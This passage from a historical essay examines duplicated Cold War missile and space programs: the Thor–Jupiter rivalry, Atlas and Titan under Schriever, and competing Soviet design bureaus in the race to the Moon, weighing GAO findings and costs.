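In August 1956 the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to limit the Army's missiles to a range of 200 miles. Wilson consulted the chiefs, who could not agree and sent him four separate statements. On November 26 he imposed the 200-mile limit and defined the Army's combat zone as reaching no more than 100 miles beyond the front line. Eisenhower had already asked why the Army wanted a missile that could fly 1,500 miles when it could not see what it hit at that distance. Only aircraft could observe targets that far away, which made such missiles the Air Force's business.

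Wilson let the Army finish developing Jupiter, but only the Air Force, which already had Thor, could put it into service. Sources disagree about how the ruling affected the Army's engineers. *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System* says that it caused the development team no unusual problems, since the Air Force's needs resembled those the Army had planned for. Deveraux cites the historian Robert Watson, who calls the ruling a shattering blow to morale. The ruling also slowed the construction of new facilities at the arsenal.

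Colonel John Nickerson, an officer at Redstone, circulated papers attacking the decision, and the Army charged him with security violations and perjury. He pleaded guilty to mishandling secrets, and a court-martial suspended him from his rank for a year. His case brought the dispute over missions into the newspapers.

Wilson's range limit was the clear ruling that the chiefs had been unable to give, but it did not last. Less than a year later, in August 1957, Taylor won Eisenhower's support for an exception for a missile that could fly about 500 miles, and in October McElroy let the Army go ahead.

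### What each side claimed

The Army argued that it had the more experienced team and the sounder missile. Its engineers fired every assembled Jupiter on the ground before flying it. They also wanted Jupiter to be mobile, because Allied bombers had destroyed Germany's fixed V-2 sites but not its mobile launch units.

In August 1957, TIME reported that the Army had recovered an intact missile nose cone from the Atlantic. The nose cone, which protects the warhead from intense heat as it falls back into the atmosphere, had flown on a Jupiter-C, a modified Redstone that the Army used for such tests, and had landed within a quarter of a mile of the planned spot. Thor had not yet flown successfully. When Wilson ordered a merger, Army scientists joked that they had been willing to call the combined missile "Thorpiter" but would now insist on "Thupiter".

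The Air Force's supporters replied that the Army was passing off test vehicles as a weapon. *The Great Missile Hoax* (1957), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine by an association that supports the Air Force, called some of the Army's launches "jerry-built test weapons and duds". It described Redstone Arsenal as an outdated gun factory where a small group worked cut off from industry. Army planners did intend to assemble the first ten Jupiter prototypes at Redstone before sharing the work with a contractor, while the Air Force had the Douglas company build Thor on a production line from the start.

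The magazine's better argument was that the missiles were too similar to justify two programs. Both used an engine that North American Aviation had developed for the Air Force, and they had the same warhead, the same range and similar guidance. The magazine accepted that competition makes sense when two approaches differ enough that one may succeed where the other fails, but it thought Jupiter would turn into something like Thor, only much later. In terms of parallel research, the engine was a shared obstacle, because a problem with it could hold up both missiles.

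The article was partisan, and it was wrong on at least one point. It claimed that the Army's only assignment was a missile for ships, although Wilson had also asked for a land-based alternative to Thor. Its confidence in the Air Force's airframe also looked less justified after another year of test flights.

### What the test flights showed

GAO compared the two programs' flights through May 1958. Only 4 of the 14 Thors flew for the full planned time, and another 4 exploded on the launch stand. Of the 8 Jupiters, 4 flew for the full time and none exploded on the stand. With so few flights, luck could explain much of the difference. The Air Force denied GAO many records, and GAO made only a limited review of Jupiter. GAO's auditors said they could not compare the programs as a whole.

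They did find a likely reason for Thor's poor record. The Air Force's first plan, in November 1955, was to fire a complete missile on the ground in May 1957 and make the first flight in July. The planners called this a "maximum risk" program, meaning they would accept a later date for a reliable weapon in return for an early demonstration. The three companies competing to build Thor then promised to fly it sooner, and the Air Force moved the first flight up to December 1956.

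The stands for ground firing were ten months late, partly because the Air Force and its contractor disagreed over who would pay for $252,530 of equipment. As a result, the Air Force flew Thors for 16 months before it completed a full-length ground firing.

The production line also caused problems. Douglas shipped Thors to Cape Canaveral, the launch site in Florida, before making changes that earlier tests had shown to be necessary. Technicians there spent an average of 137 days and 14,300 labor hours on each missile launched in 1958, while Jupiters usually flew within a month of arriving. Douglas had expected to launch 47 Thors by June 1958 for $6.5 million, but by then it had launched 16 for $9.6 million.

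The shared engine also caused failures in both programs. Its turbopump, which feeds fuel into the engine, had a defect that showed up in flight from late 1957. The Army stopped flying Jupiters in February 1958 until it had fixed the pump, and had no more failures from that cause. The Air Force kept flying, and GAO concluded that the service could have avoided losing one Thor and one Atlas intercontinental missile without disrupting its test programs. The two services knew a good deal about each other's work, but the team with the worse method was slow to adopt the better one, as with Heisenberg's plates and Diebner's cubes in Germany.

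### A committee of rivals

In August 1957 Wilson told a committee to combine Thor and Jupiter into a single missile under Air Force management. Its members were General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile agency; General Bernard Schriever, his Air Force counterpart; and William Holaday, Wilson's assistant for missiles. Medaris and Schriever were therefore judging their own work. The members' staffs produced thousands of pages of comparisons and missed a September deadline.

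While the committee was working, the Air Force began a "crash" series of Thor launches. Technicians removed more than 4,000 pounds from one missile, which then flew 2,400 miles. Although GAO does not say that the Air Force was trying to impress the committee, the series began in September, before Sputnik, so the rivalry is a plausible reason for the hurry. If so, the rivalry produced quick demonstrations. GAO found that the program accepted missing some of its technical goals.

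Sputnik went up while the committee was still arguing. On October 10 Holaday told the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense policy, that it was too early to choose. He recommended continuing both missiles until one succeeded in tests, and Eisenhower agreed. Each missile had already flown successfully, so this criterion did little to help choose between them. Eisenhower also asked about putting all missile work under one authority, as in the Manhattan Project, but did not order it. McElroy soon put both missiles into production, although neither was fully developed. The race with the Soviet Union made the government willing to pay for both missiles, but it did not end the rivalry between the Army and the Air Force or show who was right.

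### The satellite contest

The same two groups of engineers had already competed with the Navy over a satellite launcher. In 1955 Eisenhower announced that the United States would launch a scientific satellite, and the services proposed different rockets. The government chose the Navy's Vanguard on the advice of American scientists. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1957), the government wanted a program that would not interfere with urgent missile work and had never made being first a major objective. The Soviet Union used a military missile for its satellite and aimed to be first.

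Von Braun's team had lost, but the nose-cone tests for Jupiter kept the Jupiter-C in use, and a version of it could launch a satellite. After Sputnik, the Defense Department told the Army to prepare a satellite launch. A Vanguard exploded on its launch stand in December 1957. On January 31, 1958, the Army put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit, and the Navy followed with Vanguard 1 in March.

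Eisenhower denied that rivalry between the services had delayed the satellite, and the decision to use a separate, low-priority rocket explains the delay better. The Army might have reached orbit before Sputnik if the government had chosen its proposal in 1955, since a Jupiter-C had flown more than 3,000 miles in September 1956. The Army team was a useful backup, but only because another program had kept it and its rocket going.

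### What the second missile added

Thor reached its users much sooner than Jupiter.

| | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | November 1955 | November 1955 |
| First deployment | Britain, September 1958 | Italy, from July 1960 |
| Time from approval | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Later deployment | More squadrons in Britain | Turkey, operational March 1962 |
| Planned force | 4 squadrons, 60 missiles | 3 squadrons, 45 missiles |
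| Withdrawal | 1963 | 1963 |

The gap had more to do with finding bases than with technology. Early in 1958, McElroy wrote in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that he expected both missiles to be operational that December. But missiles with this range needed bases near the Soviet Union. Britain agreed to take Thor in February 1958, while the U.S. government still had to find hosts for Jupiter. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, talks with France failed before Italy and Turkey accepted Jupiter. The Air Force also disliked the plan for mobile launchers, the most distinctive feature of the Army's proposal, and the Jupiters went to fixed sites.

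Jupiter arrived too late to be the stopgap that Killian's panel had wanted until the intercontinental missile was ready. The Air Force declared that missile, Atlas, operational in September 1959, before any Jupiters were in Italy. Turkey's squadron served for about a year. According to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), the Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey in April 1963 as part of a secret deal with the Soviet Union. Thor left Britain the same year.

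The cost of two production lines is harder to establish. In November 1955 the Defense Department expected to spend $89 million on the two missiles in 1956 and $269 million in 1957. Late in 1957 officials estimated that accelerating the program would cost $570 million, for up to 16 squadrons by 1963, more than twice the seven that the United States deployed. A single-missile program would still have needed some of that money, since a larger force of Thors would also have required factories and launch equipment. The avoidable costs were those of the second missile's design, tests, and separate tooling and training. The Army's spending on missiles also left less money for its other equipment. Deveraux cites a historian's estimate that nearly half of the Army's 1957 research and development budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5 percent to new vehicles.

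The Air Force initially gave the Army half of the engines it had planned to use for missiles of this range. This could have slowed Thor, but probably not for long. By December 1958, 11 Thors were waiting at Cape Canaveral, so the delay was in preparing and launching them.

Michael Armacost, whose *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969) is the main study of the dispute, defends this kind of duplication when a technical problem is urgent, arguing that two teams learn faster than one. Wood, as noted earlier, attributes to him the stronger claim that competition produced better missiles sooner. Armacost also thought that a Secretary of Defense who understood strategy better could have made the controversy clearer. Deveraux accepts that duplication may have sped up the work, but gives more weight to the strain it put on the budget and on relations between the services.

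There is little evidence that the rivalry produced a missile sooner. Thor's schedule was already as fast as its planners thought possible before Jupiter had flown, and the rush to test Thor probably led to the loss of some missiles. The United States also turned out not to need Jupiter as a backup, because Thor worked. It could not have known that in 1955, but the two missiles shared an engine, so a fault in it would have threatened both.

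Armacost's point about learning is stronger, and the nose cone is the best example. Thor used a thick copper shield that absorbed heat. Jupiter had an ablative cone, whose surface burns away and carries off the heat. By 1960, GAO reported, the Air Force planned to replace copper with ablative cones on both Atlas and its second intercontinental missile, Titan. The Air Force had been studying more than one kind of cone, so it might have made the change without the Army, but the Army had already flown and recovered an ablative cone by August 1957.

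## Atlas and Titan: two missiles built in parallel by one service

While the Air Force was competing with the Army over Thor and Jupiter, it also had two missile programs of its own competing with each other. In 1955, while it was developing Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, it hired a second set of companies to build Titan for the same job. General Bernard Schriever managed both programs and could compare them and move parts and money between them. Nobody below the Secretary of Defense could do that for Thor and Jupiter.

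### Why Schriever wanted a second missile

In August 1954 Schriever took command of the Western Development Division, a new Air Force office near Los Angeles. The Air Force had funded Atlas modestly for years before making it an urgent project that spring. Gainor (2011) argues in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* that early atomic bombs had been too weak to justify such a missile.

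To save weight, the aircraft company Convair was designing Atlas with stainless steel fuel tanks so thin that they collapsed unless gas kept them inflated. Convair also doubted that a large rocket engine would start reliably at high altitude, so it planned to light every engine on the ground. Two of the three main engines would drop off during flight, and the third would keep pushing the whole tank, by then mostly empty.

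A two-stage missile instead drops its entire first stage, tanks included, and starts another engine high above the ground. Stumpf (2025), a historian of American missiles, traces Titan to a February 1954 RAND report in which the mathematician B. W. Augenstein pointed out that engines now started reliably enough at high altitude to make two stages feasible. By Stumpf's figures, Atlas's structure weighed 13 percent as much as its remaining propellant after it dropped its booster engines, while Titan's weighed 4.5 percent as much after it dropped its first stage. Titan also had rigid aluminum tanks that did not need inflating.

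Atlas and Titan carried different risks. Convair relied on thin tanks in Atlas to avoid starting an engine at high altitude, while Titan's designers accepted a high-altitude start to avoid thin tanks. Thor and Jupiter shared an engine, so they gave the government much less protection against a wrong design choice.

Schriever recommended a second missile in October 1954. According to a history printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1964, his office wanted one because its staff feared that the Atlas tank might not withstand the strain of launch. They also thought a second team could take greater technical risks and might produce a much better missile, and that competition might stimulate the airframe companies. The Warren Museum's *Titan I* adds that Convair could not flight-test its design for nearly three years, so the office would not soon learn whether its fears were justified.

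Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott approved the second missile in April 1955, on condition that the winning company build it in the central United States. The Eisenhower administration wanted to move missile work away from the coasts, partly to make it less vulnerable to attack. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's senior civilian for research and a strong supporter of Schriever, asked for an exemption, but Talbott refused. In October 1955, a year after the backup was recommended, the Air Force gave the contract to the Glenn L. Martin Company of Baltimore, which first had to build a new plant near Denver.

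### One manager and two sets of contractors

Schriever gave the main parts of each missile to separate firms, and for most parts he chose different firms for Atlas and Titan. GAO listed the firms in 1960.

| Part | Atlas | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and assembly | Convair | Martin |
| Engines | North American Aviation | Aerojet |
| Radio guidance | General Electric and Burroughs | Bell Telephone Laboratories and Remington Rand Univac |
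| Inertial guidance | Arma | AC Spark Plug |
| Nose cone | General Electric | Avco |
| Systems engineering | Ramo-Wooldridge | Ramo-Wooldridge |

Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company of scientists and engineers, coordinated the Atlas and Titan programs. It checked the other contractors' designs and made sure their parts would work together. Its engineers showed that a blunter nose cone would let Convair cut Atlas from about 460,000 pounds to about 240,000. They also added 600 miles to Titan's range by improving the flight path Martin had calculated.

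Ramo-Wooldridge could judge both missiles because it built neither. According to the Air Force historian Jacob Neufeld, its contract barred it from making missile components without special approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command and Control*, a chapter of the 1964 history, notes that the company gave technical advice on choosing contractors but had no vote. Convair and other aircraft companies still objected that a potential competitor could see their work. Their suspicions grew in 1958, when Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a parts manufacturer.

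The arrangement let components move from one program to the other. Schriever's office had hired second suppliers for many Atlas parts in case the first ones failed, and it moved most of these second suppliers to Titan. Aerojet, for example, began work in January 1955 on engines for a still-unnamed missile, partly as a backup to North American's Atlas engines.

Guidance parts moved the other way. In April 1955 Arma received a contract for inertial guidance, which steers a missile with onboard instruments, without radio signals from the ground. The system was meant for both missiles, but it was late and too heavy. Rather than delay Titan, Schriever's office hired Bell Laboratories in October to build a radio system. It later assigned Arma's work to Atlas alone, and the later Atlas models used inertial guidance. Atlas also gained the Mark 4 nose cone, which flew on Titan I and the last two Atlas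 models.

Program directors reported to Schriever in the same monthly meetings, which participants called "Black Saturday", so they could see how their rivals were doing and what had gone wrong for them. A board under Schriever's control could move scarce equipment or money to whichever part of the work needed it most. After one run of failures, Schriever gave each director a small figurine with a miserable face to keep until his missile had flown successfully. The figurines came back wearing halos as Atlas, Thor and Titan succeeded.

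### Production before the tests were over

Schriever's office overlapped stages of work that the Air Force had usually done in sequence, an approach he called concurrency. While engineers were still designing and testing a missile, other people built its factory, prepared its bases and trained its crews. In August 1957 the Air Force chose a base in Wyoming for the first Atlas missiles and one in Colorado for the first Titans. Atlas had flown once by then, unsuccessfully, and Titan would not fly for another 18 months.

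Overlapping the stages of the program saved time if the design proved sound. But if a test exposed a fault, the Air Force might have to change finished missiles, factory tools, launch sites and training. Atlas went through three operational models with different launch sites, from above-ground launchers to underground silos. The Air Force saved most of Titan's improvements for one new model.

The hurry also put missiles into service before they were reliable. In 1960 one of Schriever's deputies privately estimated that the Air Force's missiles were 56 percent reliable, while Congress had been told almost 80 percent. That November an Air Force board blamed inadequate testing, training and quality control. In December a faulty valve in a silo elevator at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California let a Titan drop too fast. The missile exploded and wrecked the test site.

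Neufeld reports that one official investigation found concurrency had saved a great deal of time, and that a Senate subcommittee also defended the program's management. Their argument concerns the time between design and deployment, which overlapping the two can shorten for a single missile. With two missiles, concurrency cost more because Schriever's office committed money to bases and factories for both before it had flown both, whereas Nelson would have chosen between them first.

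### The attempts to cancel Titan

Critics said that Titan doubled the basic cost of the missile program without adding much to the country's defense. Doubling is probably an exaggeration, because the two missiles shared a manager, a systems engineer and many development costs. GAO put the whole Air Force ballistic missile program, including Thor and the newer Minuteman, at about $7 billion by May 1960, with about $2 billion being spent each year. It was the largest military program the United States had ever undertaken.

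In 1956 the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, demanded a cheaper plan. That September, Schriever's office replied with a higher estimate than before, $1.672 billion for fiscal year 1958. The Air Force Council, a group of senior generals, wanted to drop Titan. Schriever answered that this might delay Atlas, because each program depended on the other's tests of parts. The council kept Titan and cut one of the planned Atlas groups instead. By November the estimate was down to $1.335 billion. The plan included 40 fewer Atlas missiles, and Schriever had reduced Titan's nose-cone tests and cancelled North American's work on a Titan engine.

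Titan suffered another setback in July 1957, when Wilson, trying to hold the cost of strategic missiles to $1 billion a year, lowered its priority but kept Atlas's high. On October 5, the day after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he approved a plan with four squadrons of each missile.

The next threat to Titan was Minuteman, which came from inside Schriever's own organization. Its solid fuel let crews keep it ready to fire, and each squadron was expected to be cheaper. Minuteman's supporters argued in 1958 that the Air Force should spend money on it instead of a larger Titan force. Blasingame, an officer in Schriever's division, replied in the memorandum *Rationale for Concurrent Development of Titan ICC Force and Minuteman System* (1958) that Titan used well-developed and largely existing techniques, although three years earlier Schriever had wanted Titan partly because it was bolder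 than Atlas. The memorandum listed arguments for spoken briefings, and Blasingame did not want them used in writing outside the command, so it is better evidence of how the office defended Titan than of what its members privately thought.

Titan's defenders won because Minuteman had not yet flown. In January 1959 the Defense Department released money for more Titan squadrons, and by November the Air Force was planning 14. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, cancelled two of them against the Air Force's advice. That left an approved force of 13 Atlas squadrons and 12 Titan squadrons. According to the *Missile Hearings* (1961), the Air Force's missile appropriation that spring was $2.792 billion.

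### Was the insurance ever needed?

Atlas worked, so the Air Force never had to replace it with Titan.

| | Atlas | Titan I | Titan II |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | June 1957 | February 1959 | March 1962 |
| Operational | September 1959 | April 1962 | June 1963 |
| Squadrons | 13 | 6 (54 missiles) | 6 (54 missiles) |
| Out of service | 1965 | 1965 | 1987 |

Atlas's first two test flights failed, and the third succeeded in December 1957. By then, Martin had been working on Titan for 26 months. If Convair's Atlas tank had proved unworkable at that point, Titan would have been roughly that far ahead of a backup begun after the failure.

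Titan would have been a late replacement if Atlas had failed, though. Titan I went on alert two years and seven months after Atlas, and Minuteman joined them before the end of 1962. Without Atlas, Titan would have been the country's only land-based intercontinental missile for several months. That period might have been longer, because the Air Force would presumably have sped up Titan, which had been hit hard by the cuts of 1956 and 1957. The Air Force also had no reason in 1955 to count on Minuteman, because solid fuel still looked impractical for a missile of that size.

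Using separate contractors also gave the Air Force less protection than it might seem. In August 1957 a panel of scientists told the Air Force that the propulsion systems of Thor, Atlas and Titan "duplicate each other in principle of operation", and recommended more variety. All three burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch. Having two engine companies could protect the Air Force against a bad pump, such as the one that destroyed several missiles with North American engines, but not against the drawbacks of liquid oxygen.

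Titan was an uncertain replacement for Atlas. Its first four flights succeeded, but the earliest missiles carried a dummy second stage and so did not test the riskiest part of the design. *The 6555th*, a history of the Air Force test unit at Cape Canaveral, records an explosion on the launch pad in August 1959 and a failed launch that December. Over the whole program, Stumpf counts 48 fully successful flights out of 67.

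### Did Titan make Atlas faster?

When critics questioned the cost of parallel development, Gardner answered that it insured against failure and saved time through competition. Schriever had asked for a second missile partly for that reason. The aircraft companies, defending their own interests as Gardner and Schriever were defending theirs, complained that competition for contracts was delaying the work. Schriever sent his superiors a ten-page rebuttal in February 1955.

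The dates offer little evidence that Convair sped up because of Martin. Lighter warheads and Ramo-Wooldridge's nose-cone studies led to the biggest simplification of Atlas, which cut its weight and reduced its engines from five to three, before Martin had a contract. In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave the missiles the highest national priority. Convair delivered its first Atlas in August 1956, when Titan was still years from flight. The 1964 history lists competition among the reasons for keeping Titan, but gives no example of an Atlas date that moved earlier because of it.

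Tournament theory would also predict a weak effect, because the contest was not close and the losing company did not lose much. Atlas first flew 20 months before Titan. The Air Force deployed both missiles, and Convair got slightly more squadrons than Martin.

Schriever's 1956 argument offers a better reason to think that Titan helped. He told the Air Force Council that Atlas needed test results from the Titan program, not that Convair would relax without a rival. He was trying to save Titan and may have exaggerated, but the transfers of guidance and nose cones show that the programs did depend on each other. If Titan sped up Atlas, it probably did so by supplying parts and data, which the Air Force could have bought without building a second complete missile.

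Lessons passed mostly from Atlas to Titan. According to *Command and Control*, experience from Atlas and Thor made Titan easier to manage. These lessons may help explain why Titan's first flights went better than Atlas's, and they suggest that the Air Force benefited somewhat from running the programs a year or two apart.

Titan may have reduced the number of Atlas missiles, since the Air Force gave up 40 Atlases in the 1956 plan to keep Titan. It does not seem to have delayed Atlas, because the council did not change the planned completion date.

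### What the auditors found

GAO's 1960 report is the main outside review of the program from those years, but it does not establish whether Titan sped up Atlas. The auditors concentrated on Thor and made no findings about competition between Atlas and Titan. Their main criticism of Titan was that the Air Force had been slow to improve it.

They wanted to know why Titan still used liquid oxygen. Storable propellants, which can stay in the missile for a year, would cut the time needed to launch from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. A Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, so a 15-minute launch left only about 15 minutes to detect an attack and decide what to do.

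The Defense Department's scientific advisers began urging the change in January 1958, and Aerojet reported the next month that it was feasible with few modifications. Schriever's division studied it for another year before recommending it in March 1959. The Air Force did not approve it until November, and postponed the first squadron's target date from October 1962 to March 1963.

GAO found no justification for the five-month slip. The net cost of the change was about $163 million, and officials told the auditors informally that money was the main obstacle. GAO replied that the delay only postponed the spending. The Air Force would not release the minutes of the committees that had considered the matter. It answered that the auditors showed "an unawareness of the magnitude of the issues", because the decision affected the whole American nuclear force as well as Titan.

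Both arguments have some merit. In 1959 the Air Force was paying for Atlas, Titan and Minuteman at once. The Vice Chief of Staff had asked the Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missiles, what lower-priority programs it would cut to pay for the new fuel. The command wanted the fuel but refused to give up anything for it. That supports the Air Force's claim that it faced a wider choice. It also means funding several missiles in parallel probably delayed an improvement to one of them, but the auditors could not check this without the minutes.

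### Titan II

The Air Force used the new fuel in a new model, Titan II, which also had inertial guidance, a more powerful second stage and a heavier warhead. Crews could launch Titan II from inside its silo, but they had to raise Titan I to the surface on an elevator. Engineers used Titan I missiles to test the new guidance system and the launch from a silo.

Titan II and the cheaper Minuteman made Atlas and Titan I look obsolete almost as soon as the earlier missiles were ready. In May 1963 the Air Force announced that it would retire Atlas and Titan I. The Titan I force served for less than three years, and its last missile came off alert on April 1, 1965. The Air Force had paid for 54 Titan I silos, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Martin Marietta SM-68A/HGM-25A Titan I* credits the missile with teaching crews and contractors how to build and run underground bases.

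Titan II stayed on alert until 1987 but was always a small part of the force. From 1967 there were 54 Titan IIs and 1,000 Minutemen, though the Titan II carried a much heavier warhead. Titan II also launched the two-person Gemini spacecraft in the 1960s, and the Air Force added large solid-fuel boosters to make Titan III, a launcher for heavy satellites. Titan's defenders had correctly argued since the 1950s that it had more room for growth than any alternative.

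A single program might eventually have reached the same two-stage design. According to the 1964 history, the Air Force would probably have chosen two stages for Atlas if it had not wanted a missile as early as possible. With two programs, it could deploy Atlas in 1959 while developing the better design in Titan.

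## Soviet design bureaus and the Moon program

Nobody had General Schriever's kind of control over the Soviet engineers who tried to beat Apollo to the Moon. They competed with one another for contracts throughout the 1960s. The N1, the giant rocket meant to carry the cosmonauts, failed on all four of its launches. The Soviet government kept the attempt secret until 1989, so most of the evidence comes from documents and memoirs that appeared later.

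### Chief designers and their patrons

Soviet missiles came from design bureaus, state organizations that did much the same work as Western aerospace companies. What a bureau could do depended largely on its chief designer's standing with the leadership. Sergei Korolev's bureau, near Moscow, built the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, and used it to launch Sputnik in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin in 1961. Valentin Glushko's bureau made the main engines. Korolev's chief competitors were Mikhail Yangel, who designed missiles in Ukraine, and Vladimir Chelomei, who employed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son.

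*Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes a kind of market inside the planned economy. The military could give two or more bureaus the same requirement and pick the best design, a practice that went back to the 1930s. After Sputnik, a new Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the work. Its officials knew missiles well but could not easily tell a sensible space project from a fanciful one. They often approved several proposals for one requirement because they feared offending a designer's patrons in the Communist Party. Yangel, for instance, had ties to Dnepropetrovsk, where Leonid Brezhnev had been a Party secretary.

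Designers exaggerated what their systems could do, promised early completion dates and warned that the Americans were ahead. Competition with the United States intensified the rivalry among Soviet designers, because a designer could nearly always find an American project that seemed to justify his own.

### The quarrel over propellants

In June 1960 the government approved a rocket to put 60 to 80 tons into orbit and gave the job to Korolev. Nobody had decided what it was for. Korolev wanted to send people to the planets, but he and his staff also promised "space battle stations" to win approval. The missile forces had not asked for it, and that September one of their generals wanted to know what military use a 75-ton spaceship would have.

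Korolev and Glushko then fell out over the fuel. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a form of hydrazine, storable propellants that ignite on contact and are very poisonous. Korolev preferred liquid oxygen and kerosene, which can lift more for the same weight of propellant. Glushko had a technical reason for caution about oxygen, since his last large single-chamber oxygen engine had repeatedly exploded on the test stand in the early 1950s. Both men cited American practice, Glushko the new fuel in Titan II and Korolev the oxygen engines of the Saturn rocket.

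Korolev and Glushko had known each other since the early 1930s. During Stalin's purges each had to denounce the other, and Korolev later worked as Glushko's deputy in a prison for engineers. They stayed on good terms until the mid-1950s. In 1959 Korolev tried and failed to replace Glushko's engines on the R-9 missile with those of Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had no experience with rockets.

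In 1961 Korolev paid both Glushko and Kuznetsov to work on engines for the N1 rocket. Khrushchev ordered a commission to review the rocket, and it met for two weeks in July 1962 under Mstislav Keldysh, the mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences. Korolev estimated that developing oxygen engines would cost 8.1 million rubles, compared with 18.9 million for Glushko's. He also argued that Kuznetsov's design, which wasted less gas in driving its pumps, would avoid the earlier explosions. The commission voted unanimously for Kuznetsov's engines.

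This was an early choice by competent people, which neither Speer's commission on the German missiles nor the American committee on Thor and Jupiter managed. Glushko still refused to build oxygen engines for the N1 and kept asking the government to reopen the question. According to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), Khrushchev invited Korolev and Glushko to his country house in June 1963 and tried to reconcile them, but failed.

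Glushko could refuse because he had another customer. The missile forces were expanding quickly and wanted storable fuels, and his bureau won all the major contracts for large first-stage engines. Although the government had decided against him on the N1, it continued to pay his bureau well for missile engines.

### Rival rockets and a divided program

Glushko also took his engines to Korolev's competitors.

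| Rocket | Chief designer | Engines | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Korolev | Kuznetsov, liquid oxygen and kerosene | Approved 1960, four failed launches, dropped in 1974 |
| R-56 | Yangel | Glushko, storable | Approved April 1962, stopped June 1964 |
| UR-700 | Chelomei | Glushko, storable | Approved 1967, stopped 1968 |
| UR-500 (Proton) | Chelomei | Glushko, storable | Smaller rocket, first flown in 1965, long in service |

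Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* compares work on the UR-700 to a NASA contractor losing a contract but continuing with its own version. By then, more than 500 organizations were working on the N1.

The landing itself had no firm approval until 1964. At the June 1963 meeting Korolev estimated that it would cost 10 to 12 billion rubles, and Khrushchev hesitated. A few months later, according to his son, Khrushchev was considering a joint landing with the United States. In May 1964 NASA put a full-size model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit, which alarmed Soviet managers. On August 3 the leadership approved a plan to land a cosmonaut in 1967 or 1968.

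The same decree gave Korolev the landing and Chelomei a flight around the Moon without a landing, with a new one-person spacecraft on the UR-500. Less than two years earlier, the government had approved Korolev's own plan for a flight around the Moon. Siddiqi could not find a clear reason for the change, though Chelomei's plan did avoid the four or five dockings in orbit that Korolev's needed.

A year later Chelomei's spacecraft was far behind schedule. According to Siddiqi's history for NASA, a commission visited both bureaus in September 1965. Chelomei's staff showed it wooden models, while Korolev's showed at least ten metal ones that technicians were working on. Korolev had asked the government to end Chelomei's project and put all the resources into the N1. Instead, a decree of October 25 combined a stripped-down version of Korolev's spacecraft with Chelomei's rocket, and kept the flight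 around the Moon separate from the landing program. Siddiqi likens this to NASA running one project to fly around the Moon and another to land there, each with its own rocket and spacecraft.

Korolev's advice was self-interested, but a single program would have avoided some duplicate work. The forced partnership still nearly succeeded. Two uncrewed spacecraft, Zond 5 and Zond 6, flew around the Moon in September and November 1968. Both had serious failures on the way home, so the managers cancelled a two-cosmonaut flight planned for early December. Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon later that month.

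### Four launches

Korolev had planned to launch several N1s and assemble the lunar ship in orbit. In late 1964 his bureau switched to a single launch, as NASA had, probably to save money and partly because officials liked to match American choices. The N1 then had to lift about 95 tons instead of 75. Engineers raised the number of first-stage engines from 24 to 30 and the launch weight from 2,200 tons to 2,750. Korolev paid bonuses of 50 to 60 rubles for every kilogram they saved. Only one cosmonaut would land, and he would have 25 seconds to choose a spot.

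The bureau also decided not to build a stand that could fire the whole first stage on the ground, so the engineers would not learn how its 30 engines behaved together until the rocket flew. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's longtime deputies, fought the decision and resigned in 1964.

The first N1 took off on February 21, 1969. Two engines shut down within seconds, and the rocket was lost about a minute into the flight. The second fell back onto its launch pad on July 3 and destroyed it, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The third and fourth failed in June 1971 and November 1972. None of the four completed its first-stage burn.

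In May 1974 the government merged Korolev's old bureau with Glushko's and put Glushko in charge. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he told the staff almost immediately that he had no use for the N1, although moving its planned cargoes to new rockets would take at least eight more years. Two complete N1s were awaiting launch. Glushko's new rockets used liquid oxygen and kerosene, the combination he had refused to work with in 1962.

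### How the program compared with Apollo

| | Apollo | Soviet landing program |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a landing | May 1961 | August 1964 |
| Choice of a single launch | 1962 | Late 1964 |
| First flight of the Moon rocket | November 1967 | February 1969 |
| Weight the rocket could put into orbit | About 130 tons | About 95 tons planned |
| Landing | July 1969 | None |
| Approximate spending | $25 billion | 2.5 to 4.5 billion rubles |

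The low figure for Soviet spending comes from the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov, who trained for the Moon and told PBS that funding, not character, decided the race. The high figure comes from the 1989 article in the newspaper *Izvestia* that first revealed the program. The official exchange rate was about one ruble to the dollar, but it is a poor guide to what the money bought. It is safer to compare the spending with Korolev's 1963 estimate of what a landing would take. The Soviet government spent less than half that amount.

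### How much of the failure was due to rivalry

The late start is enough to explain why the Soviet Union did not land first. Even a successful first flight of the N1 would have come only five months before Apollo 11. Nikolai Kamanin, the general who oversaw cosmonaut training, thought after Apollo 8 that a Soviet landing was at least two or three years away. Rivalry had little to do with the delay before 1964, which came mainly from Khrushchev's doubts about the cost. But Glushko's refusal deprived the N1 of the country's best engine designer in the years when the program might have made up time.

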